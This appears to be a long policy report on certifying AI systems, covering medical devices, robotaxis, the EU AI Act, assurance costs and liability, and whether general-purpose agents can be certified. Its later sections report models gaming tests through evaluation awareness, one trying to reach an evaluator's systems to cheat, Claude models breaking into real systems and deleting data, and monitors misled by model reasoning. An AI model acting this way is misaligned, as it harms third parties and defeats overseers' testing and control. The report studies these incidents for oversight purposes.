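A predetermined plan preserves the standard of the original tests, so the quality of those tests matters. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the public summaries of 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Only 368 reported a study design, and six of these were randomised trials. Of the 305 that described how they collected data, 252 had used existing records. Among the 323 that reported a sample size, the median was 300.

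A sample of 300 cases is small. If 100 of them have the disease and the device finds 90, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. A model might also do well on old scans and still fail to help, for instance because doctors ignore it.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals for every device on the FDA's list in December 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Three devices had studies of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Manufacturers may have tested other devices in studies they didn't register, and a tool that only reorders a queue may not need a trial that tracks deaths. But most of the devices have no public evidence that they improve patient outcomes.

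Evidence about how the devices perform in use is even more limited. The review of 691 devices found 489 reports of adverse events, involving 36 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Companies had recalled 40 of the devices, mostly because of software problems. A report does not prove that the device caused the harm. Hospitals notice when a machine breaks down, but they may never report a tumour that both the software and the radiologist missed. Nobody knows how many patients the devices examined, so the counts cannot be converted into rates.

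### Utah's prescribing pilot

An authority can also begin with close supervision and relax it as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026, Utah started a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

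If the first 100 patients pass without a serious error, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that the rate of such errors is below 3%. After 500 patients without one, the limit is 0.6%. This is reasonable evidence against frequent mistakes, but an error that affects one patient in 2,000 would probably not have appeared yet. The weekly sample may not reveal it quickly either. If the system treated 1,000 patients a week and physicians checked 50, they would see such an error about once in 40 weeks.

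The short list of treatments probably protects patients more than the count does, because it limits how much harm a wrong choice can do. The full count also applies only if the model stays the same. If the company replaced the model after the 400th patient, only the last 100 reviews would concern the new one.

### Compared with Level A

None of this is nearly as rigorous as aviation's Level A. The medical software standard has looser test coverage requirements, and even a test with no errors in 300 cases supports only the claim that the error rate is below 1% per case.

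The comparison is somewhat unfair to the FDA, because a doctor usually sees the same image and can overrule the software. The nearest equivalent in aviation is Collins' altitude network, which advises a pilot and is at Level D. The FDA also weighs benefits against risks, so it can reasonably accept a device that misses 10% of cases if doctors working with it miss fewer than they would alone. Its 1,614 authorisations show that a regulator can accept trained models on modest evidence for uses of moderate risk, but they are not a precedent for a model that flies an aircraft.

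Aviation could adopt the predetermined plan, but the pass marks would be much harder to meet. A company can repeat a test with 400 misplaced tubes for every update. A Level C developer who relied on operating experience alone would need about 300,000 more failure-free flight hours after every retraining. At Level A, a plan agreed in advance would remove the need for another application, but the applicant would still have to complete billions of hours of testing.

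## Who requires a certificate, who can issue one and who pays

A developer who has gathered all this evidence still needs a reason to submit it for certification. The law provides one for aircraft, because airlines may not carry passengers in an unapproved type. Most software falls under no such law, so a company that had its product certified would be paying for something its competitors do without. This would keep certified AI rare even if neural networks were easy to verify.

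### Approval, self-certification and neither

Cars need approval before sale in Europe, Japan and many other countries. An authority examines one version of the car, called a type, and the manufacturer guarantees that every car it builds matches that type. In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their cars meet federal standards for brakes, lights, crash protection and so on. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some cars to check, and can order a recall if it finds a defect. Most other software reaches its users without approval or self-certification.

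The same vision network would need an authority's approval as part of an aircraft, at most the manufacturer's own declaration as part of an American car, and neither in a phone app that describes photographs.

### Driverless cars in American cities

Private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by CTV News. The American cars carry passengers without a federal certificate for their driving software. The federal government traditionally regulates the vehicle, and the states license the driver. Driving software is part of the vehicle but does the driver's job, and the federal standards do not test how well it drives. A car with a steering wheel and pedals can therefore meet every federal standard regardless of what software drives it. A car without them may need an exemption from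 rules that assume a human driver.

States fill this gap in different ways. In California, a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test driverless cars, another to deploy them later, and a third from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Arizona mainly asks for a written statement that the cars obey traffic law and can reach a safe stop if the software fails. A 2025 Texas law requires state authorisation, which is also based largely on the company's own statements.

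California's permits matter most because the state can take them away. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and said one reason was that the company had withheld some of the video. Cruise recalled 950 cars, and General Motors gave up the robotaxi business about a year later.

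The Cruise recall was a software update. Updates work well for systematic faults because one correction can reach every car within days. But federal law doesn't require anyone outside the company to test the new version before it is released.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules don't cover systems that only assist a driver. Drafting them took roughly ten years, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

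According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a manufacturer must run a safety management system and test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must also present a safety case that the automated driving system can do the entire driving task, and keep monitoring and reporting after release. This is close to the voluntary standard UL 4600, except that an authority can now require it. As Sidley points out, the rules set no single performance threshold, so two authorities could accept cars with quite different crash rates.

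The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The version under this agreement is numbered 185 and covers passenger cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The other treaty, a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China, has no mutual recognition. A country that votes for a rule under the 1998 agreement must consider it for its own law but may decide against it. An American company could therefore use the new rules to sell in Europe while US federal law stays the same.

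The secretary of the UN working party behind the rules expects them to take effect in January 2027, according to an AFP report carried by CTV News. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is already writing mandatory national standards based on them. Older vehicle rules also need changes, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) counts 92 proposed amendments to 88 of them. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls the new rules a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology". That seems right, since no authority has yet had to decide how much evidence is enough under the new rules.

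### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers far more than vehicles. It bans a few practices, leaves most AI alone and imposes duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. A system can also be high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring, credit scoring, face recognition or the operation of a water supply.

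The company that puts a high-risk system on the market, called the provider, must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data and keep technical documentation and logs. It must also write instructions, make human oversight possible, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Conformity assessment is the procedure for checking all this before sale. Depending on the system, the provider does this itself or pays a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated to carry out such assessments.

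| AI system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Software that sorts job applications | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a water or electricity supply | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Face recognition at a distance | A notified body, or the provider alone if it has fully applied harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnostic software that already needs a notified body as a medical device | The same notified body, with the Act's requirements added | 2 August 2028 |
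| Safety component of an industrial machine | Whoever the machinery rules require, once the Commission has added AI requirements to them | 2 August 2028 |
| Part of an aircraft or car | The aviation or vehicle authority, under its own rules | No single date |

In a self-assessment, the provider checks its quality management system, compares its documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it developed the AI system as documented. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces this half-page procedure. A notified body's assessment also covers the quality system and the documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex VII* adds continuing surveillance of the quality system.

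The European Commission's *AI Act* describes safety components in critical infrastructure, the second row of the table, as systems whose failure could endanger citizens' lives and health. Surprisingly, under *Article 43* their providers assess them without any outside body, so the result is a declaration rather than a certification. The Commission may later extend outside assessment to these uses, but must first consider whether there are enough notified bodies to do it.

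The Act applies indirectly to aircraft and cars, because the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future aviation and vehicle rules, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to treat industrial machinery the same way, so that the same machine would not fall under two overlapping sets of rules. The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A network that only saves electricity in a lift motor no longer counts as one, unless its failure could endanger the passengers.

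A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider specified in the first assessment don't count as substantial. The FDA's predetermined change control plans work in a similar way.

None of this gives a system an assurance level. The Act applies the same list of requirements to a program that sorts job applications and one that helps a surgeon, and it has no grade above "high-risk". It doesn't set a failure rate or a level of test coverage. An "appropriate" level of accuracy might be 90% for one product and 99.99% for another, and the provider proposes which. A buyer who sees a mark of conformity therefore knows that somebody has checked the system against the requirements, but not how rarely it fails. If the system is part of a medical device or a machine, any grading comes from the standards for that product.

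### One standard and too few assessors

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. The European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

These standards matter because if a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the whole set in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that they missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August 2025, and that only one harmonised standard had appeared by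 the time of the update.

The EU listed EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard covers the provider's quality management system and, like ISO/IEC 42001, concerns the organisation, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". The standards for testing a model's accuracy or judging its data are still in development.

The missing standards also affect who assesses a product. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it has applied harmonised standards. For a product with high-risk AI, those standards must also cover all of the Act's technical requirements. If the rules applied today, no manufacturer could use this option unless the Commission filled the gap with its own specifications. Without those specifications, notified bodies would have more work, and they are short of people who know both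 machine learning and safety engineering.

As a temporary measure, the EU lets notified bodies that already assess medical devices, lifts or toys assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, before they are designated under the AI Act. They must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028. According to the amendment's preamble, this power lasts 18 months, so it would end about six months before the rules for these products start. Any delay in processing the applications could leave manufacturers queuing for the few bodies already designated.

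National authorities are late too. Germany's law to implement the Act cleared its upper house only in July 2026. In *KI-MIG*, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, welcomed the law and called for supervisory capacity to be built up quickly. The association has an interest in this because its members would get much of the assessment work, but the shortage is real.

### What the evidence costs

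The Commission's estimate of the extra cost of compliance with the Act, the figure most often quoted, is €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). If an engineer costs €150,000 a year, the upper figure pays for about three months of work. That may cover documentation and a modest assessment, but it doesn't indicate the cost of developing software to Level A or ASIL D.

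Companies seldom publish what high-assurance development costs them, so this section uses a rough calculation. It again assumes that an engineer produces requirements and tests for ten lines of existing code a day.

| Software | Lines | Work | Cost at €150,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small runtime for a fixed set of networks | 20,000 | 9 person-years | €1.4 million |
| All of PyTorch's C++ code | 900,000 | 400 person-years | €60 million |

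This estimate assumes ten lines of code a day, and the cost would halve at twenty. It excludes the assessor's fees, tool qualification and the evidence for the model itself.

At €1.4 million, a certifiable open-source runtime would be cheap for an industry. If 20 manufacturers shared the cost, each would pay €70,000. But if the result is free for everyone, each manufacturer does better by waiting for the other 19 to pay, so the runtime may never get written. Public laboratories can do the work instead, as ONERA does with the code generator ACETONE. Companies can also pool their engineers. In June 2025 eleven carmakers and suppliers, including BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen, agreed to develop open-source car software together. Or a supplier can keep the code free and sell the safety manual and certificate to the companies that need the evidence.

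The AI Act leaves this cost with the manufacturer. Commercial suppliers of components for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers that publish a component under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The exemption is sensible, because volunteers would otherwise stop publishing. But a manufacturer that builds a medical device on PyTorch can't demand documents from PyTorch's developers.

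Under a related rule, if a company modifies someone else's AI system so that it becomes high-risk, the original provider must normally hand over documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing. The provider is exempt if it clearly stated that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. An assessor can therefore be left without much of the evidence they would want because of one sentence in the terms of use.

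### Assessors who depend on the applicant

The UK government hopes to solve the capacity problem with a private market. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimates that the country's AI assurance industry was worth £1.01 billion in 2024 and could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. It also acknowledges "numerous barriers" for independent firms, and its roadmap lists quality, skills, access to information and innovation as the main challenges. Customers can't easily tell a good assessment from a poor one, few people combine the necessary skills, and developers are reluctant to show outsiders their models and data.

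Access is the most awkward of these for a certifier. An aviation authority gets the documents it asks for because the applicant can't sell the aircraft otherwise. Where no law requires a certificate, the developer decides what the assessor sees, and an assessor who writes a harsh report may not be invited back. Law can change this. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to the most advanced general-purpose models, although Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit has 36 staff.

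The applicant normally pays the assessor, which creates a similar dependence. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the rules at the time did not generally oblige a notified body to make surprise inspections or examine the implants themselves. The EU has since made surprise inspections of medical device manufacturers compulsory. The case is a warning for the AI Act, because the Act's first harmonised standard also concerns the quality system.

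A provider of face recognition may usually choose any notified body, including the most lenient. The rules reduce this problem for certain AI systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model. The provider applies to the Commission, which passes the work to a notified body, so the provider still pays but doesn't choose the assessor.

### Liability

Companies also have a reason to produce safety evidence when they might have to pay for harm their products cause. In August 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver was using its Autopilot system. The case did not involve a certificate. After a verdict that large, a carmaker may find it easier to justify spending a few million dollars on better evidence.

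The EU is making it easier for injured people to claim compensation from manufacturers. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that a defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless, and courts presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements. Open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a manufacturer that builds it into a product is liable for its defects. The AI Act also puts the risk on that manufacturer.

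Certificates vary in how well they protect their holders in court. Meeting a federal standard does not by itself shield an American carmaker from claims. But since a Supreme Court decision in 2008, makers of medical devices with the FDA's premarket approval have been largely protected from state-law claims about the devices' design. Clearance through the 510(k) procedure, which is less strict, gives much less protection. Few AI devices go through premarket approval, so hardly any AI companies have had the stronger protection.

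Liability works poorly when victims can't tell what harmed them. A driver knows about a crash, but a patient may never learn that a program overlooked a tumour. A small company can also go bankrupt before it pays damages. Written evidence creates a legal risk for the company too, because the other side's lawyers can use a careful list of known failures against it.

### Incumbents and delay

Certification costs are largely fixed, which favours large companies. The €1.4 million runtime adds €14 to the price of each product if a company sells 100,000, but a start-up that sells 100 would have to add €14,000. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the amendment gained time without correcting this. The EU lets smaller companies use simplified documents, but their models need as much testing as a large company's.

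The postponement also favours systems already on sale. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the new rules apply, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A provider could rush out a product in November 2027 and then avoid improving it.

Certification can also help newcomers. A hospital has no means of judging an unknown company's model, so it may buy from a famous company unless an independent body has vouched for the newcomer's model. Mutual recognition could let a small robotaxi company enter dozens of countries with one approval. These benefits depend largely on the requirements being public, because a newcomer can't plan for terms that a large competitor has agreed privately with the regulator.

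The argument about delay is harder to answer, because people die when an approval process holds up a safer product for a year. Suppose a new driving system has a 75% chance of preventing 50 serious injuries a year and a 25% chance of causing 200, and that a one-year assessment would reliably show which it will do.

| Policy | Expected effect in the first year |
|---|---|
| Assess for a year, then release only a good system | No change |
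| Release at once and never notice a bad system | 12.5 more serious injuries |
| Release at once and recall a bad system after three months | 25 fewer serious injuries |

The American approach does better here than prior approval if bad systems are recalled quickly, but otherwise it does worse, and the damage continues every year. The result depends on how soon people notice a bad system and how much harm it can do before then. Robotaxi faults are fairly easy to notice and contain, because crashes are visible, companies must report them, and a small fleet can grow gradually. A fault in an airliner can do far more harm before anyone notices it, since the first sign may be a crash that kills everyone on board. A diagnostic model's misses may go unnoticed for years, and both the United States and Europe require prior approval for such models. The AI in a water supply could be just as hard to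 judge from outside, but the EU accepts the provider's own assessment of it.

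## Whether a general-purpose model or agent could be certified

A program that reads X-rays or controls a water supply has one job, so an assessor can at least ask how well it does that job. A general-purpose model, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, writes software, answers medical questions and translates contracts. When it runs as an agent, it also acts on other computers. The strongest argument that nobody could certify such a model has four premises:

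1. A certificate needs a stated use and an operational design domain (ODD), and a general-purpose model has neither.
2. Tests have to represent service, but recent models often recognise that someone is testing them.
3. The certified version has to stay fixed, while companies keep changing the models they host and the tools those models use.
4. Somebody has to bound the system's behaviour outside the tests, and in 2026 agents took harmful actions that pre-release testing had not predicted.

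A certificate requires all four conditions, so failing any one rules it out. The main reply is that an assessor could certify a configuration instead of the model alone, just as aviation authorities approve an aircraft and not the software by itself. A configuration would consist of one version of a model, the actions it may take, the safeguards around it and the task it does. This reply deals well with the lack of a defined use and the changing version, but is less convincing on testing and on how the model behaves outside the tests.

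### A stated use

The operational design domain (ODD) of a runway detector is a short list of conditions, but a chatbot's users can type anything. If a developer declared the chatbot's ODD to be "questions in English", the evidence would have to cover every subject users might ask about, including drug doses and bridge calculations, and no test set represents that range.

Most of the difficulty of certifying a general-purpose model goes away if a hospital uses it only to copy the appointment date out of referral letters. The requirement is precise, and a clerk can check the answers. The assessment doesn't have to cover anything else the model can do. If the model copies 3,000 dates correctly in a row, the zero-failure rule puts its error rate below one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Ordinary code can also reject any output that isn't a date in the coming year.

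Certifying a general-purpose model in a specific configuration works to the extent that the buyer gives up generality. People buy these models largely because they don't have to list the uses in advance. A coding agent on a company's network has a task, such as "fix the failing tests", but no list of the situations it may encounter. Even narrow configurations have a short record so far, since none of the 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list uses generative AI.

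### Tests that the model recognises

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. One reason is that recent models often recognise when they are being evaluated. Researchers call this evaluation awareness and usually detect it from statements in a model's written reasoning that the situation may be a test.

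Evaluation awareness undermines the statistics of testing. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves once in every 100 cases that it does not recognise as tests. If a developer runs 3,000 tests, the model will fail to recognise about 30. The chance that it behaves well in all 30 is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so the developer would probably see 3,000 clean results and conclude that the model misbehaves less than once in 1,000 uses. In service, if it never mistakes real use for a test, the model would misbehave about once in 100 uses, which is ten times that limit.

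A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it, but an assessor would still have to show this. The usual evidence would be more tests, which the model might also recognise.

Models also cheat in tests. UK AISI describes a cybersecurity evaluation that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. The institute uses an automated monitor to look for cheating and treats its counts as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some attempts.

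Under the configuration reply, the developer should test the model on real work instead of invented scenarios. In shadow mode, a model that copies dates from letters is given the hospital's real letters, but only a clerk's answers go into the hospital's system, so the inputs contain no signs of a test. Shadow mode works less well for agents, because an agent's second step depends on what its first step did. If nobody carries out the first step, the agent gets either no response or a simulated one.

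### A fixed version

Many providers let customers choose a dated version of a hosted model, but they often retire old versions within about two years, while a car may stay on the road for fifteen. A manufacturer can avoid this mismatch by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, where nobody else can change it. The manufacturer can also fix the instructions and allow only tools that it controls. A configuration is much easier to freeze without web search.

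The safeguards are harder to freeze, because people are actively looking for ways around them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, and a "universal" jailbreak works across many kinds of request. According to a UK government announcement of December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. A filter may therefore protect much less a few months after it is approved, even if its code hasn't changed.

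Unlike a brake controller, a model that accepts input from strangers can face people trying to defeat its safeguards. Its certificate would need to permit quick updates to those safeguards, perhaps under a plan agreed in advance, as the FDA allows. The assessor would have to judge the company's ability to respond to new attacks as well as the version submitted for certification.

### Actions that nobody had tested for

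The best evidence for the last premise comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and a much longer analysis. In each case the model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the exercise and left the connection open.

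| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real |
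| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task |

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reading of evidence and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It had reported milder forms of both before, but had not anticipated these cases in its tests. It had never set a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

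An average failure rate can hide such a fault when the situation that triggers it is rare. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests and training and found no other case as serious. The four incidents comprised seven runs, so the overall rate was roughly one in 69 million. But in a reconstruction of the exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

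Even the 30% is uncertain, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the result implies for real systems. Evaluation awareness may make a model behave better because it recognises a test, or worse because it mistakes a real system for one.

Defenders of the configuration reply can cite the same incidents. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic ships with its products, as is standard in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic replayed the three main incidents and found that one product's cyber filters would have blocked all three, while its coding tool's filter on automatic actions would have blocked two. A working barrier between the exercise and the internet would have prevented all four incidents. On this view, the incidents involved a configuration that nobody proposes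 to certify, a model with no safeguards and an open internet connection.

That is a fair answer, but the barrier was also part of the intended configuration, and it failed without anyone noticing. The greater the possible harm, the stronger the evidence an assessor would need that the barrier works. The component inside the barrier can also attack it. According to Anthropic's July account, OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. In ordinary run-time assurance, a faulty controller may mislead its monitor by accident, but it doesn't search for a way around the monitor.

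### Drafting an email and sending it

The difference between certifying a model and certifying a configuration is easiest to see when the model stays the same. In an example with invented figures, a clinic receives 200 emails a day about appointments and preparation for surgery, and one in 200 of the model's replies contains a serious mistake, such as telling a patient to keep taking a blood thinner before an operation.

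| | The model drafts, a nurse sends | The model sends |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted action | Write text into a window | Send a message to any address |
| Safeguard | The nurse reads every draft | None |
| Serious mistakes that reach patients | One in ten days, if the nurse catches nine in ten | One a day |
| An incoming email says "forward this patient's file to me" | A strange draft waits for the nurse | The file may leave the clinic |

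An assessor could reach opposite conclusions about the two columns without learning anything new about the model. But the drafting configuration depends heavily on the nurse. If fluent drafts make the nurse careless and half of the mistakes get through, one reaches a patient every two days. The certificate would also have to cover the nurse's workload and training.

Engineers can improve the sending configuration with conventional code that, for example, allows replies only to the address on the patient's record, blocks attachments, and takes every date from the booking system. This code stops the leak to a stranger, and engineers can test it like any other software, but it can't check whether the advice about the blood thinner is right. To address that, the clinic could restrict the model to choosing among 20 replies written by doctors. The model would then be a classifier with 20 possible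 outputs, which would be far easier to assess but much less capable as an assistant.

The clinic could also use the model's drafts as evidence of whether it can safely send replies itself. To show that fewer than one reply in 10,000 is seriously wrong, the clinic would need 30,000 drafts in a row without a serious mistake, which would take 150 days at 200 drafts a day. The emails would be real, so the model would have few signs that it was being tested. With the error rate assumed here, it would fail on about the first day. A better model might pass, as long as the version stayed the same throughout and someone more reliable than a hurried nurse checked the drafts.

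### What developers' terms allow

A company that wants to certify a configuration also needs the model developer's permission, and developers' terms favour having the model draft output for a person to review over letting it act alone. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, medicine and the safety components of products. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 lets companies offer consumers legal, medical or financial advice from Claude if a qualified professional reviews it first and the company discloses the use of AI.

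Google Cloud's 2024 terms for generative AI were stricter, ruling out clinical use and any use that needs a regulator's clearance or approval. That would exclude most of the products discussed so far. Models with downloadable weights can also come with restrictions. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3 forbids using the models to operate critical infrastructure, transport technology or heavy machinery. Other developers publish weights under the MIT or Apache licences, which contain no such restriction.

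These are contract terms, not findings about safety, and a large customer may be able to negotiate different ones. They still matter to an assessor because a manufacturer is unlikely to get test records and notice of defects from a supplier whose terms forbid the product.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) have begun to write structured safety arguments about the model itself. The simplest kind is based on what the model cannot do. In a 2024 template for cyberattacks, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues break the risk into the tasks an attacker would need help with, choose easier tests as stand-ins for those tasks, and argue that a model that fails the tests cannot add much danger. This argument no longer holds once models improve enough to pass the tests. After the break-ins of 2026, nobody could make it about Claude Mythos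 5 and cyberattacks.

Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report of October 2025 makes a broader argument about Claude Opus 4. It concludes that there was a very low, though not negligible, risk of the model's own misaligned actions contributing significantly to a catastrophe. In outline:

1. Training and tests give no sign that the model consistently pursues harmful aims.
2. If it did have such aims, it would struggle to carry out elaborate sabotage without giving itself away.
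3. Monitoring and ordinary checks by staff would probably catch an attempt.
4. These points together make each plausible route to a catastrophe very unlikely.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a separate team within Anthropic reviewed the report. Both agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning and evidence behind it.

The weakest step in the argument for certification is the inference from good behaviour in tests to good aims in service. Evaluation awareness directly weakens this inference, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in service. Anthropic's later experience with newer models also weakens it, since its pre-release audits of those models "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

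The monitoring step is not fully independent of the model it checks. New monitors that Anthropic was trying out, which read a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. This is a common-cause failure, since the same bad argument accompanied the harmful action and made the check on it fail. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, so a developer can reduce the problem by monitoring actions instead of explanations.

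According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the safety of advanced systems increasingly depends on audits before release, monitoring in use, and investigation of incidents. Outsiders' role has grown most in investigating incidents. Anthropic has given METR wide access to transcripts and staff to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR has this access by agreement, whereas aviation accident investigators have similar access by law.

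### Hassabis's call for certification

The incidents also changed what industry leaders ask for. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told a summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026 that the attacks by AI agents were early warnings of worse ones within a year or two. He called for an international standards body. Aristegui Noticias' *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro* (2026) reports that he also called for a certification process that is proportionate to the risks and can adapt quickly as the technology changes. The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke to journalists before the summit and asked for "real and effective safety standards" like those of other industries.

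Hassabis had published a more detailed plan in July. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) compares the proposed body to FINRA, which is funded by the US financial industry and polices brokers under a federal regulator. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the system worked well, approval could become compulsory in the United States, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for urgent action*. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar calls, but ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* reports that China wants a global organisation open to all countries rather than a US-led one.

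Thirty days is enough time for many tests. The runs in Anthropic's incidents took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. A tester with 1,000 copies of a model could complete 72,000 ten-hour tasks in 30 days. If none failed, the tester would conclude from the zero-failure rule that the failure rate is below one in 24,000. It is harder to choose tasks that resemble what people will do with the model after release.

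### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Proposals in Congress have grown stronger during 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) summarises a June draft under which a federal centre would license private "independent verification organisations" to audit developers. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models, in a bill that would also override state AI laws.

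*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills as of 4 December, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for release | The regulator's approval | Meeting safety standards set by the government | No binding federal safety standards |
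| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would apply to models that a company uses only internally, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but object that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

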